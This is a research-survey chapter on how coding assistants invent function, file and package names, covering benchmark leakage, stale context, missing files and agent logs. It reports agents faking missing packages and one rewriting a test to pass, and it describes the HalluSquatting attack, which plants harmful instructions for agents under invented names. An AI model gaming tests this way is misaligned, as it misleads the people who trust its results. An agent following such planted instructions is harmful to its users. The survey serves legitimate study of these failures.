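Another flaw can make context look more useful than it is. To create a task, benchmark makers often delete a function from a finished project but leave the code that calls it. If they delete `void_order` from the shop and ask a model to write it again, the payment file may still contain `void_order(order_id, "payment failed")`. That line shows how other code uses the function, which is information a developer writing `void_order` for the first time would not have.

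In some repository-level benchmarks, the project already contains calls to the function the model is asked to write, and these can reveal details of it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) calls this "future context leakage" and names RepoBench and CrossCodeEval among the benchmarks affected. Ma, Koul and colleagues measured its effect on REPOCOD, Liang and colleagues' benchmark of 980 Python functions. Imports, comments and nearby code can reveal the function even after the calls are deleted, so Ma, Koul and colleagues had an agent edit each project into a plausible earlier state, before the function existed.

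The paper's own system, SpecAgent, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explore a project in advance and prepare context for a smaller model that writes the code. The table compares SpecAgent's pass rates on the cleaned and original projects.

| Model that writes the code | No context from other files | SpecAgent, cleaned projects | SpecAgent, original projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.22% | 27.86% | 30.92% |
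| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.37% | 27.96% | 34.29% |

The benefit of context appears larger on the original projects than on the cleaned ones, by about a quarter for Qwen3-8B and two-thirds for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some of this difference may not come from the cleaning, because on the original projects SpecAgent gathered its context at the moment of completion instead of in advance. Most of the benefit remains on the cleaned projects.

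Leakage seems to matter much less for simple retrieval. On the original projects, BM25 raised the pass rate by only 1.33 points for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger, so leaked code cannot have added much. An agent, by contrast, can find the leftover calls and work out what the missing function must do. Ma and colleagues measured pass rates on one benchmark, so the effect of leakage on fabrication remains unknown.

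Leaked code could have a considerable effect where it contains the names a model needs. RECUBE's extra tools find callers of the missing code, which would exist if a developer were rewriting an old file but not if the file were new. XREPOTEST may have a similar problem in Rust, where developers usually keep a function's unit tests in the same file as the function. The whole-file setting may therefore have given models the project's own tests, including the correct imports and names. If so, the 12-point fall in Rust, the largest in the benchmark, overstates what a model would gain from a file that has no tests yet.

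## What happens when context is stale, irrelevant or missing

Most of these benchmarks give the model correct text from the project. In everyday use, a search index may hold an outdated version of a file, a search may return irrelevant snippets, or the model may never receive the file it needs. In several experiments, researchers cause these failures on purpose and record what the model writes.

### Outdated snippets

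Suppose the online shop adds a third argument to its function, making it `void_order(order_id, reason, notify)`, but the assistant's index still holds the old definition. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, using 17 real changes to function signatures in five Python projects. They took the old and current signatures from the project versions just before and just after each change. The model had to complete a short wrapper that calls the function, and nothing in the prompt showed whether a snippet was old or new.

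| Snippet in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: current call / outdated call / neither | GPT-4.1-mini: current call / outdated call / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 / 2 |
| Outdated | 0 / 15 / 2 | 1 / 13 / 3 |
| None | 1 / 0 / 16 | 1 / 0 / 16 |

Outdated snippets changed the kind of mistakes the models made but hardly lowered the number of correct answers, because the models already failed 16 times out of 17 without a snippet.

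The 16 failures without a snippet are the most relevant to invention, but Weng and colleagues do not report what those answers contained. They checked each answer against patterns for the current call and the outdated one, and these answers matched neither. The models may have invented a function, written its logic themselves or left a placeholder. Invention seems likely, since the system prompt allowed only code and no explanation, and the sample prompt in the paper gives the function's name only in the snippet. The one task that both models got right was a call to `Session.get` in the requests library, which is common enough for a model to recall from training. The paper's supplementary files include the raw answers, so readers could still count any inventions.

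Few of the outdated calls are fabrications in the narrow sense. Of the 28 from both models, 22 left out a new argument, five passed an argument that the function no longer accepts, and one rebuilt the old function inside the answer. Every function still existed, because the study covers only changed signatures. If the project had renamed or deleted the function, a model that copied the old snippet would have called a function that no longer existed.

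When the prompt contained both the old and current definitions, outdated calls fell to four of 17 for Qwen and five of 17 for GPT-4.1-mini, whichever definition came first. So failing to retrieve the current definition causes more outdated calls than retrieving an old one alongside it.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. The system prompt told the models to treat the retrieved text as the available evidence about the project, and they had no way to check it. In earlier trials by Weng and colleagues, strong models mostly ignored misleading snippets when the task named the intended API or version. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's result of 15 out of 17 is wide, from about 66% to 97%. Qwen scored perfectly with current snippets because the researchers kept only tasks it could do with them.

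### Outdated memory and outdated instructions

The outdated information can also be in the model's memory, even when the prompt is correct. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) took a task that uses Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, and renamed some of the library's symbols, such as `BaseModel` to `RexBase`. The models used the supplied name consistently for only 30% of the renamed symbols when there were five, and for 18% when there were ten or 19. They often went back to the familiar name or mixed both in one file, and they made up a third name only when more than five symbols were renamed.

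The familiar names count as fabrications here because the renamed library does not contain them. As with `ndx.average`, a model may write a familiar name even when the correct one is in its context.

Many projects contain an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and these files also go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) takes its test cases from real repositories whose instruction files still point to a path the project has since moved.

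Mohammadi and colleagues measured how an outdated written standard can affect agents' code. They gave agents a project whose existing code followed good conventions, for example in how it handled money and timestamps. The agents followed those conventions in 100% of their decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no written standard, and in none when an outdated standard demanded worse practices.

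These were style choices, so the result is weak evidence about how often agents invent names. An outdated file path may also do less harm than an outdated convention, because an agent that tries to open the path gets an error.

### Irrelevant snippets

The best-known test of irrelevant documentation is from 2024, so its rates are out of date. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. A function counts as "rare" if it appears at most ten times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and "common" if it appears more than 100 times. A call is valid if it uses the right function with arguments that fit its signature.

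Without documentation, GPT-4o made valid calls in 93.66% of tasks with common functions but only 38.58% of tasks with rare ones. In the tasks with rare functions, about 53% of its invalid calls were to functions that do not exist, so it invented a function in roughly a third of those tasks.

Jain and colleagues then added one piece of documentation to each prompt, using a search set to find the right documentation only half of the time. Valid calls to rare functions rose to 47.94%, but valid calls to common functions fell by 39.02 points, to 54.63%. If GPT-4o still got about 94% of the common functions right with the correct documentation, it must have got only about 16% right with the wrong documentation. It seems to have used functions from the prompt in place of ones it could already call correctly.

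This is probably not strong evidence that irrelevant context makes models invent more. The wrong documentation described real functions, so a model that copied one of them misused a real name rather than inventing one. Jain and colleagues do not break down the failures with documentation by type, so the number of invented functions could even have fallen while validity fell sharply.

The much smaller StarCoder2-3B did worse on common functions with documentation than without it unless the search was right more than 80% of the time. When the search always found the right function, documentation containing only the function's name raised valid calls from 41.80% to 52.73%, and adding the list of arguments raised them to 86.82%. This fits the Huawei experiment, in which 44% of calls were still hallucinated when the prompt included a plain list of valid APIs.

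Search quality also made a large difference in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026). On 2,139 Java completion tasks, a model trained to cope with noisy snippets reproduced the original code exactly 15.33% of the time when BM25 retrieved the snippets and 26.79% of the time when embedding search did. The training had added only five percentage points with BM25.

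Wrong code in the prompt is most harmful when it looks right. In *Coding in a Bubble?*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models to adapt reused code to a new project. In one example, the code combined two status flags with `+`, but the project needed the bitwise operator `|`. GPT-4o kept the `+`, giving it a probability of 100%. When the researchers left the operator blank or replaced it with an obviously wrong `-`, GPT-4o correctly wrote `|`. The method was named `add`, which probably made `+` look right.

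The benchmark contains 3,683 mismatches of this kind. The best of four models, Kimi-K2, fixed only 52.47% of them, even with the surrounding project in its prompt. The mistakes are not invented names, but a snippet that mentions `cancel_order` and comes from an old version of the shop or another project could mislead a model in the same way.

### Retrieving only when the model needs help

If documentation helps with unfamiliar functions and can harm familiar ones, the software should retrieve it only for the unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues used the model's first attempt to decide:

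1. The model writes the call without any documentation.
2. The software looks up the function in an index of all the functions that exist. If it is missing, the software retrieves documentation and the model tries again.
3. If the function exists, the software finds the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the function's name. If this is below 0.8, it also retrieves documentation.
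4. Otherwise, the first attempt stands.

The table shows GPT-4o's results, again with a search that found the right documentation half of the time.

| Documentation | Common functions | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.66% valid | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| Always | 54.63% valid | 53.33% | 47.94% |
| Only when a check calls for it | 94.15% valid | 82.00% | 55.43% |
| How often a check called for it | 3.41% of tasks | 9.33% | 50.56% |

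Selective retrieval did better than constant retrieval even for rare functions, probably because wrong documentation no longer led the model to replace calls it had already got right.

The two checks catch different mistakes. In the shop example, the index check would reject `cancel_order` but accept `void_invoice(order_id)`, a real function that does the wrong thing. Only low confidence could reveal that error. With StarCoder2-3B, the index check alone protected performance on the common functions, but only 35.96% of calls to rare ones were valid, compared with 46.07% when the software always retrieved.

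The confidence check would also have caught `getReact()`, because it uses the lowest token probability and CodeLlama-7B gave that name's first token only 41%. This suggests that a model's probabilities often reveal uncertainty that is not visible in its answer. The model still writes the guess, though, so outside software has to check the probabilities. A real but unsuitable function passes both checks if the model gives it a high probability.

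For a private project, static analysis can build the index from the code. The index has to stay current, or the software will reject new functions and accept deleted ones.

### Long files and summarized histories

When a project is larger than the context window, a code assistant has to work without some of it, and a long input may cause problems even if it fits. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 bug fixes and small features from eight open-source C projects. For each task, the model received the file it had to change and got one attempt.

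The success rate first rose with file length and then fell. Chong and colleagues suggest that very short files contain too little information and very long files contain too much to track. The files averaged 1,317 lines when GPT-4o succeeded and 4,972 lines when it failed.

All three models used names that the project does not define. A static analyser found 31 undeclared identifiers in GPT-4o's code, 50 in Ministral3's and 20 in Qwen3-Coder's, but none in the developers' own changes. One task was to write a function that returns the size of a JSON object. GPT-4o and Ministral3 called `hashtable_size()`, and Qwen3-Coder read a field called `entries`, but the real field is `size`. The file in the prompt contained none of the invented names, and the hash table was probably defined in another file.

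In another task, GPT-4o wrote `deque->head` even though it had the structure's definition in the same file, where the field is named `first`. Many programmers call the front of a queue its head, so the model probably again used a common name instead of the project's own.

File length does not explain the invented names very well. In the researchers' manual check, GPT-4o's code failed to compile because of undeclared names in 18 of 75 changes to FFmpeg, a video library, but in only one of 22 changes to wolfSSL, an encryption library. The median file was about 1,100 lines long in FFmpeg and 24,000 in wolfSSL. The success rate is also hard to interpret, because these two projects supply most of the longest files and may be harder to work on regardless of file length.

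Mohammadi and colleagues isolated the effect of length by placing a required number in the prompt, adding irrelevant text after it and then giving the task. An agent running Claude Sonnet solved all 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters. DeepSeek, without tools, solved all 80 at every distance up to 200,000. Neither solved any when the number was missing. So length alone did no visible harm, at least for a single number surrounded by unrelated text, which is easier to find than one method among hundreds with similar names.

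The location of irrelevant material may matter more than its amount. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each succeeded in two of three runs on a clean project. When Mohammadi and colleagues added irrelevant code to files that the agents had to edit, Claude succeeded in one of six runs and Codex in two of six. Adding separate documents that the agents could skip did not lower either success rate. With so few runs, these results are at most suggestive.

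In long agent sessions, the history of files read and commands run eventually fills the context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual solution, compaction. When the history reaches a set length, the software has the model summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary. Codex warns its users that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

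Exact details are the first to go. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) mentions specific numbers, exceptions to rules and fine distinctions, and function names and argument lists are details of the same sort. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the loss formally. If H₁ and H₂ are different histories and C is the summarizing step, it can happen that

C(H₁) = C(H₂) although H₁ ≠ H₂

The agent might have read `void_order(order_id, reason)` in one history and `void_order(reason, order_id)` in the other. If both summaries record only that orders.py contains the function for cancelling orders, the model can no longer tell which argument order is right and has to open the file again or guess.

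Developers have tried to limit the damage from compaction. *CliffCompaction* (2026) presents a method that keeps the user's instructions and the model's own output word for word through two rounds of compaction, then discards them. This avoids distorted summaries but loses more information. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, describes an agent that has the model check each summary for lost information.

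No published study seems to count invented names before and after compaction. In the closest test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 16 rules once, then assigned it up to 96 unrelated tasks. The agent followed every rule throughout, even with about 140,000 tokens of history. But nothing had dropped out of the context window, so the test shows only that the agent could use information it still had.

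### Text that does not contain the answer

A search can also return text on the right subject that lacks the needed fact. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context*, for question answering, not code. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each example's context as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93% of a difficult set of 115 examples.

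The stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well when the context was sufficient, but when it was not, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Models also declined less often with retrieved text than without it. This is partly desirable, because the text lets them answer more questions correctly. But together with the wrong answers, it suggests that related text can make a model more likely to guess.

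If code assistants behave the same way, partial context could raise h₀, the rate at which a model invents a name when the real one is missing from its context. The effect may be small in code completion, where models already guess nearly every time. It could be larger in chat, where a model given none of the shop's code might reply with a request for it, but one given three neighbouring files might not.

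Declining whenever the context is insufficient would be a poor rule for factual questions, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They could fill gaps from memory or work from partial clues. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, and the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. Memory helps much less with a private function, so a model that declined would lose fewer correct answers.

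### Missing files

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the most direct test on code by deleting files that an agent needed. Each task contained eight groups of Python files, and each group depended on a number stored in a single file. They deleted all eight of those files and the tests, which would also have revealed the numbers. The agents could search the project, but it no longer contained the numbers.

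| Model | Agent software | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file | Carried on in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Claude Code | 8 of 8 trials | none | none |
| Claude Fable | Claude Code | 6 of 8 trials | none | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 8 trials | none | 6 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 1 of 8 trials | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI | 0 of 8 trials | none | 8 |
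| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 0 of 6 trials | none | 6 |

Agents that carried on without the missing information made up numbers or left placeholders. Since an arbitrary number is practically impossible to guess correctly, the share of trials in which the agent didn't report being blocked roughly measures g, the rate of guessing when information is missing. It ranges from 0% for Opus to 100% for GPT-5.

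The agent software could explain part of this variation, but the four Claude models all ran in the same program and their rates still ranged from zero to 87.5%. So guessing is not inevitable when an agent lacks information. Rates on factual questions would not have predicted the result for Opus. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the questions it could not answer, although the two tests may have used different versions of Opus.

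Even if a model reported in all eight trials, its true reporting rate could be as low as about two-thirds. A separate set of 96 trials with Haiku gave a rate of 13.5%, similar to the first set. The result for GLM-5.2 is the least certain, because in another experiment with a similar set-up, opencode looked for its task in the wrong folder and the researchers left it out.

The missing item was also a number, not a function. An agent is unlikely to mistake a guess at an arbitrary number for knowledge, but it may do so with a function name as natural as `cancel_order`, so guessing could be more common with names. Nobody seems to have tested this by deleting a function's definition and every use of it, then counting the invented calls.

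### Missing packages

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on repositories that needed a package the agents could not legitimately obtain. In one case, the package was on a company server the agent could not reach, and in another, the download required a certificate it did not have. The agent had to set up the repository so that its tests would run and pass, which was impossible without the package.

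Without further instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got the tests to pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a substitute package with the expected name. Asking the agents to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, made no difference.

This is a different kind of fabrication from a call to `cancel_order`. The agent has just created what the import refers to, so a check for undefined names would not flag it. In a modified copy of a real project, nonebot2, a secret key was missing. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, invented one and then changed the test to expect it.

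Matter then tried several remedies. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the tests still passed.

| Addition to the task | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that names substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain, with a ban on substitutes | 3 | 0 |
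| The direct instruction and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen faked the package in only three runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit.

A rule was less effective in SetupX, an existing agent for setting up repositories. Qwen3.5-Plus still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs when its prompt banned substitutes. In one run, it quoted the ban and acknowledged that it should report failure, then wrote the package anyway, justifying this as "providing the missing dependency".

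The full set of remedies, which included a proper tool call for reporting problems, reduced faked set-ups in SetupX from 15 of 16 runs to none. In Repo2Run, another agent of this type, 13 of 16 runs still ended with passing tests with the same remedies. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced the agent's original prompt and removed its repeated reminders to pass the tests. The same model, with the same package missing, went from faking it almost every time to reporting the problem every time once the instructions put less weight on passing. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

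## Fabrication by agents that can search the repository

Matter's agents faked packages they had no legitimate way to get. In ordinary work, the file or function an agent needs usually exists, and the agent can find it by searching. Logs of agents at work show how often they still refer to things that don't exist, and what happens next.

### Bad calls in 4,398 recorded runs

The largest count comes from Shan and colleagues, who studied logs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, as it tried to fix reported bugs in Python projects. In 4,398 runs, the agent made 120,801 tool calls. Of these, 9,595 (7.9%) relied on something that did not exist, such as a missing file or a function that the module did not define. To find these calls, the researchers searched the logs for error messages and for commands that the agent's editor had rejected. Two researchers then compared each suspicious call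 with the project as it was just before the call, and a third settled disagreements.

| What the call got wrong | Number of calls | Share of bad calls | Share of all calls | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File or folder path | 4,157 | 43.3% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Import or package | 2,346 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 15.7% |
| Function, attribute or other name in code | 1,677 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 10.7% |
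| Format of the tool call, or state of the editor | 1,411 | 14.7% | 1.2% | 5.1% |

The last row is mostly misuse of the agent's own tools, such as passing a search command's arguments in the wrong order. Without it, the rate is 6.8% of calls. Badly formatted calls also came in long streaks, with 1,220 in 101 runs, so a few runs must have repeated the same mistake many times.

Some of the packages in the second row are real, because a call counts as bad if the package is missing from the machine, even if it exists on PyPI. In a later test by Shan and colleagues, for example, an agent kept trying to use NumPy where it wasn't installed. The 1.9% is therefore not comparable with the roughly 5% of package mentions that Churilov found to be invented.

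Bad calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Much of this gap could be due to length, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%. The remaining difference does not show that invented names made the runs fail, because a hard bug in an unfamiliar part of the project could cause both.

### The age of the models

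The paper is from October 2026, but the runs come from a collection of 80,036 that the cloud company Nebius released in 2024. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, several open-weight models produced them. The later rounds mostly used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which Nebius had trained further on earlier runs.

Nebius was collecting training data, so the runs don't represent how a programmer would have used an agent, even at the time. Some runs used a temperature as high as 1.2. Only 17% of the runs in the full collection solved their task.

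Shan and colleagues also ran SWE-agent with a much newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, while a program checked its calls against the project before they ran. The program flagged an actionable problem in 79 of 475 runs, or 17%, compared with 43.9% of the older runs. In a separate test on 385 tasks, it flagged 50 of the 3,829 calls it checked, or 1.3%, and 46 of those 50 then failed.

The checking program caught 72% of bad calls in a benchmark drawn from failed runs and 53% in the older successful runs. But even if it missed half of Qwen3.8's bad calls, the true rate would be under 3%, well below 7.9%. The tasks also differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the drop. Still, the 7.9% is a poor estimate for agents in late 2026.

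### Guesses that an error message corrects

Suppose an agent working on the online shop runs a script that begins with `from orders import cancel_order`. The import fails, so the agent opens `orders.py`, finds `void_order` and fixes the script. Shan and colleagues would count the first run as a hallucination. If the agent had searched the project for `cancel_order` and found nothing, they would have counted no hallucination, although the agent would have learned the same thing. So the count depends partly on how an agent checks whether a name exists.

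Guessing first can even be the efficient choice. After a wrong guess, agents took a median of three steps to reach a working call to the right target. Looking a name up first takes about one step. If r is the probability that a guess is right, as in the formula for h₀, then guessing costs on average

3 · (1 − r)

extra steps, which is less than one when r is above two-thirds. Guessing that a project has a `README.md` is therefore a good bet. A private function name is a bad one. Even at a success rate of 15%, the upper limit in the Huawei experiment, guessing would cost about 2.5 steps.

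The median recovery also used 22,400 tokens. Most of these were probably repeated text, because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. The average context in the Nebius runs was between 8,000 and 15,000 tokens, so three steps at that length would account for the total.

These medians cover only the mistakes that the agents recovered from. Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 episodes, each starting with a bad call, and in 30.3% of them the agent never retried the call. It carried on for a median of 18 more steps and then failed the task. The agent may have had good reason to abandon the call, such as finding another approach, and failed runs tend to be long anyway. The episodes also leave out commands that the editor rejected, which make up just over half of all bad calls, because agents rarely repeat them in a form that the researchers could match.

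With Qwen3.8-27B, the bad calls wasted time but do not seem to have much affected how many tasks the agent solved. It solved 48 of the 79 tasks in which the checking program had flagged a problem, and the same number when the program blocked the calls in advance.

A corrected guess is still a fabrication, because the agent wrote a name that does not exist, and the error message raises c without lowering g. But programmers mainly care about the fabrications that remain in the finished code, and the rate of those can be far lower, as it was for the agent's Go tests in XREPOTEST. Shan and colleagues did not measure how many remained.

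### Mistakes that produce no error

Their count can also be too low, because it only includes calls that caused an error, and many invented names don't cause one. Suppose the shop records an order's state in `order.status`, and an agent writes `order.cancelled = True`. For most Python objects, this creates a new `cancelled` attribute, so the script finishes normally and the order remains active. An invented option in a settings file usually has no effect either, and a call to a nonexistent function only fails if a test reaches that line.

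Tool errors therefore help agents correct the fabrications that are easiest to notice. The 7.9% figure includes badly formatted calls and real packages, which inflate it, but it also leaves out silent failures, which nobody has counted.

An agent can also be wrong about code that does exist. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, studied this kind of mistake in program repair, where a model has to find and fix a bug. They gave three models, including GPT-5, 832 real bugs from the Defects4J collection. Along with each fix, the model had to produce one piece of evidence that it understood the bug:

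- the existing tests that expose the bug
- the lines of code that run during those tests
- a new test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one

The models named exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs. The researchers inspected 44 poor predictions of which lines would run, and 39 involved branches, such as if-else statements. Of 185 mistakes in the new tests and other evidence, 46 came from leaving out a condition needed to trigger the bug.

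Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the fixes passed the developers' tests. Cai and colleagues also checked 812 fixes by hand and found "repair hallucinations" in 72.7%, including some that passed every test. In 45.9% of these cases the model misidentified the cause of the bug, and in 18.5% it chose the wrong way to fix it.

These figures don't measure how often models invent names. Cai and colleagues use "hallucination" for any fix or evidence that the available facts do not support, so an ordinary wrong fix counts. They also count the whole answer as a hallucination if its evidence is missing a single test or line. The models answered from a prompt, whereas an agent could have answered the first two questions by running the tests.

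In the study, better evidence generally went with successful fixes, but some fixes passed even though the model had misread the bug. Finished code that contains no invented names may likewise come from a run in which the model made many mistaken assumptions.

### Agents that do not search

Search tools can reduce fabrication only if the agent uses them. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often agents used them when asked to download public repositories. A GitHub address contains the repository's name and its owner's name, but programmers usually remember only the repository's name. If a programmer asks an agent to "clone" (download) a repository by name, the agent has to supply the owner.

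The researchers first asked six models without tools for the command to download each repository. The models gave a wrong address in 0.9% of answers for five well-known repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% for ten popular repositories from 2025. The gap probably reflects what was in the training data, as in the Huawei comparison.

Spira and colleagues then tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web, with three models, nine wordings of the request and five recent repositories. It gave an address in 1,381 runs.

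| What the agent did first | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the web | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

These results fit the earlier formula for F neatly. The agent searched in 68% of the runs, so

F = 0.68 × 0.066 + 0.32 × 0.991 ≈ 36%

The agents did not search in a third of the runs, and those runs produced nearly 90% of the wrong addresses. Better search results could have prevented only the remaining 10% or so.

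The agent chose when to search, so the runs with search also differed from those without it in other ways. But most of the models had also been wrong almost every time when they had no tools, so search is the most likely explanation for the difference. Even with search and the safest wording, about half of the addresses were wrong for one repository whose name was easily confused with others.

How often the agent searched depended heavily on the model. In a larger test with a plain request to clone a repository, four of the six models searched in 59% to 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs, and it gave a wrong address in every run where it did not search and in none of the others.

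In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs, and all 155 addresses it gave were right. Without tools, it was wrong 72.3% of the time on the same repositories. So in each Cursor run it must have searched, given the right address without searching, or given no usable address. Claude Opus was similarly careful in the missing-file test by Mohammadi and colleagues.

A single fabrication rate for a product would hide the effect of wording, because small changes to a prompt could reverse which model searched more often. When told to clone one particular repository, Sonnet never searched, while Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Sonnet searched in 80% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 10%.

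The study concerns public addresses, and an agent may well be more willing to search its open project than the web. No published study seems to compare how often agents invent function names when they search the project first and when they don't.

*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It had models work out how unfamiliar APIs behave by calling them, then used Claude Code to sort the three strongest models' failures by cause. Too little exploration was the most common cause, at 48.7%, and together with reasoning errors it accounted for over 90% of failures. Hallucination, defined here as citing a result the model had never seen, was among the causes of the rest. The models seldom tried inputs that could have disproved their current theory. They rarely made up evidence, but they often stopped exploring too early and relied on a guess.

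### Comparisons between products

Of the available comparisons, Sean Park's *Slopsquatting* comes closest to showing which tool invents least. Trend Micro, a company that sells security software, published it in 2025. The title refers to attackers registering package names that models tend to invent.

Park had a model write 100 web-development tasks, each requiring several Python libraries from the previous 12 months. Eleven models then wrote code for the tasks, working without tools. Most answers contained no invented packages, but tasks that combined several new libraries typically produced two to four. Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented packages and ran them by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor. Cursor had extra tools for searching the web and looking up current documentation.

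Claude Code and Codex reduced invented packages by "roughly half", according to Park, and Cursor with live lookup had the fewest. The report shows the counts in a coloured chart but gives no overall rates.

This is weak evidence about the products. Park chose the ten tasks on which the models without tools had done worst, so some of those models' high counts were probably bad luck, and they might also have produced fewer fabrications on a second run. Cursor also picked its own model for each request, so its result combines the effects of the model and the lookup tools. The agents were starting new programs, so the test provides little evidence about whether seeing an existing project helps.

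The tasks contained invented names, which is a more serious problem. The appendix lists five of the products' answers, which include 11 packages that Park could not find on PyPI. The tasks named eight of them. For example, one task asked for "the latest VulcanMind inference library", and Claude Code listed `vulcanmind`. The model that wrote the tasks had presumably made these names up. Two of the other three, `serverless` and `serverless-python-requirements`, belong to the JavaScript ecosystem, so the agent seems to have invented only one. These examples therefore mostly show agents following false instructions, as in the final test by Djire and colleagues. A careful agent should have reported that the library did not exist, but failing to do so is different from inventing it.

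Later industry studies cover more cases but do not compare products. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* (2026) examined 36,870 package upgrade recommendations made without live data and found that 27.76% named a version that does not exist. In a follow-up with newer models, the rate was about one in 16, according to Compare the Cloud. These models also advised "no change" more often, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer recommendations. Sonatype, which sells live data to users of coding agents, concludes that such data matters more than model size alone.

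Endor Labs, another security company, found that only one in five package versions recommended by code assistants both existed and had no known security flaws, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*. The other four in five include both invented versions and real ones with known flaws, so the figure doesn't give a rate of fabrication.

There appears to be no fair head-to-head comparison of products. A fair test would run the same model in each product on the same existing projects, repeat every task several times, and count invented names both during the run and in the final code. Spira and colleagues tested several products, but often with different models. For instance, Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave a wrong address in 82% of the runs that produced an address, while Cursor CLI ran the newer Gemini 3 Flash and did far better.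 The difference could come from the product, the model, or both.

Comparisons based on packages may also give packages too much weight. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) covers 26,760 pull requests. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. If each pull request in that 1.3% added one package, and 5% of those packages were invented, an invented package would appear in about one pull request in 1,500. An agent in an established project mostly uses what is already there, so its fabrications are more likely to concern the project's own files and functions.

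### Cases from practice

Individual cases cannot establish rates, but they show problems that benchmarks miss. For example, an invented name can become part of the local context. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traces the name `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of 47 model-written "skills", files that tell agents how to do particular tasks. People copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories.

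An agent that read one of these files and ran its command would have been using its context correctly, not inventing a name, and better retrieval would only have made it more likely to find the false name. Eriksen registered the package to keep attackers from doing so, then saw one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts do not show who or what downloaded the package.

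Because `react-codeshift` is now registered, a check against npm would find it and no longer reveal the original mistake. Spira and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale. Their attack, HalluSquatting, relies on different models inventing the same names. An attacker who registers such a name can place harmful instructions there for agents to download. The invented address works, so the agent gets no error that would prompt it to search. Spira and colleagues demonstrated the attack on several coding assistants under controlled conditions and informed the companies before publishing.

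A second problem is that the code an agent needs may be outside the repository it can search. GitLab's *Contextual Dev Assistant*, an entry in the company's public issue tracker, describes an assistant that worked well within one repository. However, a customer reported more hallucinations and wrong suggestions as tasks involved longer chains of dependencies across repositories. A fall in c would produce this pattern, although the entry gives no numbers and quotes only one customer. The entry proposes letting the assistant read related repositories and having it report when it lacks access to one.

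Borghoff, Minas and Schopp's *Learning to Code with Context* (2025) describes a course at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich in which student teams write computer games in Java, starting from a sample Battleship program. General-purpose chat tools had no access to that program and almost never gave helpful answers about it, so the teachers built an assistant that retrieves the course's documents and source code. It runs on the university's own computers for data protection. Their evaluation is qualitative, so it does not measure how much less often the assistant invented names.

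## Blocking invented names and retraining the model

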